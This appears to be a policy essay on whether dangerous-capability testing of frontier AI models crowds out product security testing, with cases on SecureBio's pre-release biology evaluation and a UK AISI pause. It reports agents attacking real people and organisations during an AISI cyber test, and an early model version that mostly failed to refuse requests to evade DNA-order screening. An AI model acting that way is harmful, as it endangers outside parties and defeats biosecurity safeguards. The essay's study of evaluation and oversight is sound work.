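Axios reports that researchers often have to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that its speed of use is capped. If one group sends a million queries to measure hacking skill, a group testing prompt injection may have to wait. This meets two of the conditions for competition, because the access is limited and either group could use it. But it isn't clear that groups doing different kinds of testing have shared a connection, and two biology teams could delay each other just as easily. The company can also raise the cap, probably more quickly than it could hire a specialist.

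Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thinks the short deadlines, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seem to result from outside testing being voluntary. Companies decide whether to let testers use an unreleased model, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. If Chan is right, cancelling biology evaluations would do little for people who test products, because the company would still control when they got the model and how much they could use it.

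Developers can withhold access to a model, and AISI then can't run either kind of test on it before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on September 25 that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. DSIT had announced in July that AISI had access agreements with the major developers. AISI did test later models from both companies that autumn.

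Giving outside evaluators better access could cause some crowding out inside companies. Charnock and colleagues want these evaluators to have more time and deeper access, which requires protections such as temporary accounts, encrypted file transfers and records of who looked at what. They warn that a company's staff may lack the experience to set these up, and that those who have the experience may lack the time. Such staff are likely to be security engineers, so more outside capability testing could leave them less time to protect products.

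This is a specific and plausible mechanism, but Charnock and colleagues present it as a risk and don't measure it. They also think companies can reduce the burden by following common standards, which would shorten negotiations over each test, and by appointing one person to coordinate with evaluators.

Doing more capability testing months before the product is finished could reduce competition with product security testers for access and engineers in the last few weeks before a release. Many product security tests have to wait for the finished product, with its real permissions and filters. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the most important barrier because a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal evaluations. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to happen during training. The company would still have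 to repeat some capability tests on the final model.

### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an outside organisation that assesses biological risks, got access to the model on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio had 18 days for the assessment, but only four before its first findings were due.

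Those four days were enough to find a problem. One of SecureBio's benchmarks tests whether a model will help someone get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to stop dangerous orders. OpenAI's earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, even with their biological classifiers turned off. With the classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests.

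Versions with the full production safeguards had blocked every request, so the fix strengthened a second line of defence. The fix still matters because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers.

SecureBio used the same benchmark to measure capability. A version of the AI model with no biological safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra. One set of tasks thus measured both how well the AI model could do something dangerous and how reliably it refused. Like the shared weeks in the model, this work served two purposes, though neither was product security.

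The account contains little sign that biology testing competed with product security. SecureBio's virologists would not otherwise have been testing ChatGPT's connection to Gmail. Any competition was probably for the OpenAI engineers who changed the model between October 30 and November 6. Those engineers might have postponed a defence against prompt injection, or might have worked only on biology anyway.

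Late fixes can also create work for other testers. When a company retrains a model to refuse more biology requests, the model's behaviour may change in other areas, so the company should repeat at least some of its prompt injection tests. A biology problem found four days before release could therefore take up the product security team's time, even if the two teams share no staff. This is another reason to test for dangerous capabilities early.

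### Two months without the riskiest tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the clearest published case of a body moving staff between capability testing and security. It did so after agents attacked real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. AISI reported the incident on August 4, 2026, and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation activity.

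In between, several AISI teams worked on security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. They tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. AISI doesn't say how many people were involved or what they would otherwise have done.

AISI had limited staff, some of whom could do either job, and leaders who could reassign them. But effort moved from capability testing to security, the opposite of the shift critics describe. The security work protected outsiders from AISI's own tests and did not directly make any company's browser or email assistant safer.

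AISI paused the tests to avoid another incident, so a larger staff would not have prevented the pause. More engineers might have shortened it by finishing the security work sooner.

The pause also shows that the two kinds of work may have to happen in sequence. AISI could not safely run its riskiest cyber evaluations until its environment was secure, however many evaluators it had, so taking engineers away from security to run more of them would have been self-defeating. A company that tests strong hacking models on its own network also has to secure that network first to test safely, but it can run those tests while a product it sells, such as an email assistant, is still vulnerable.
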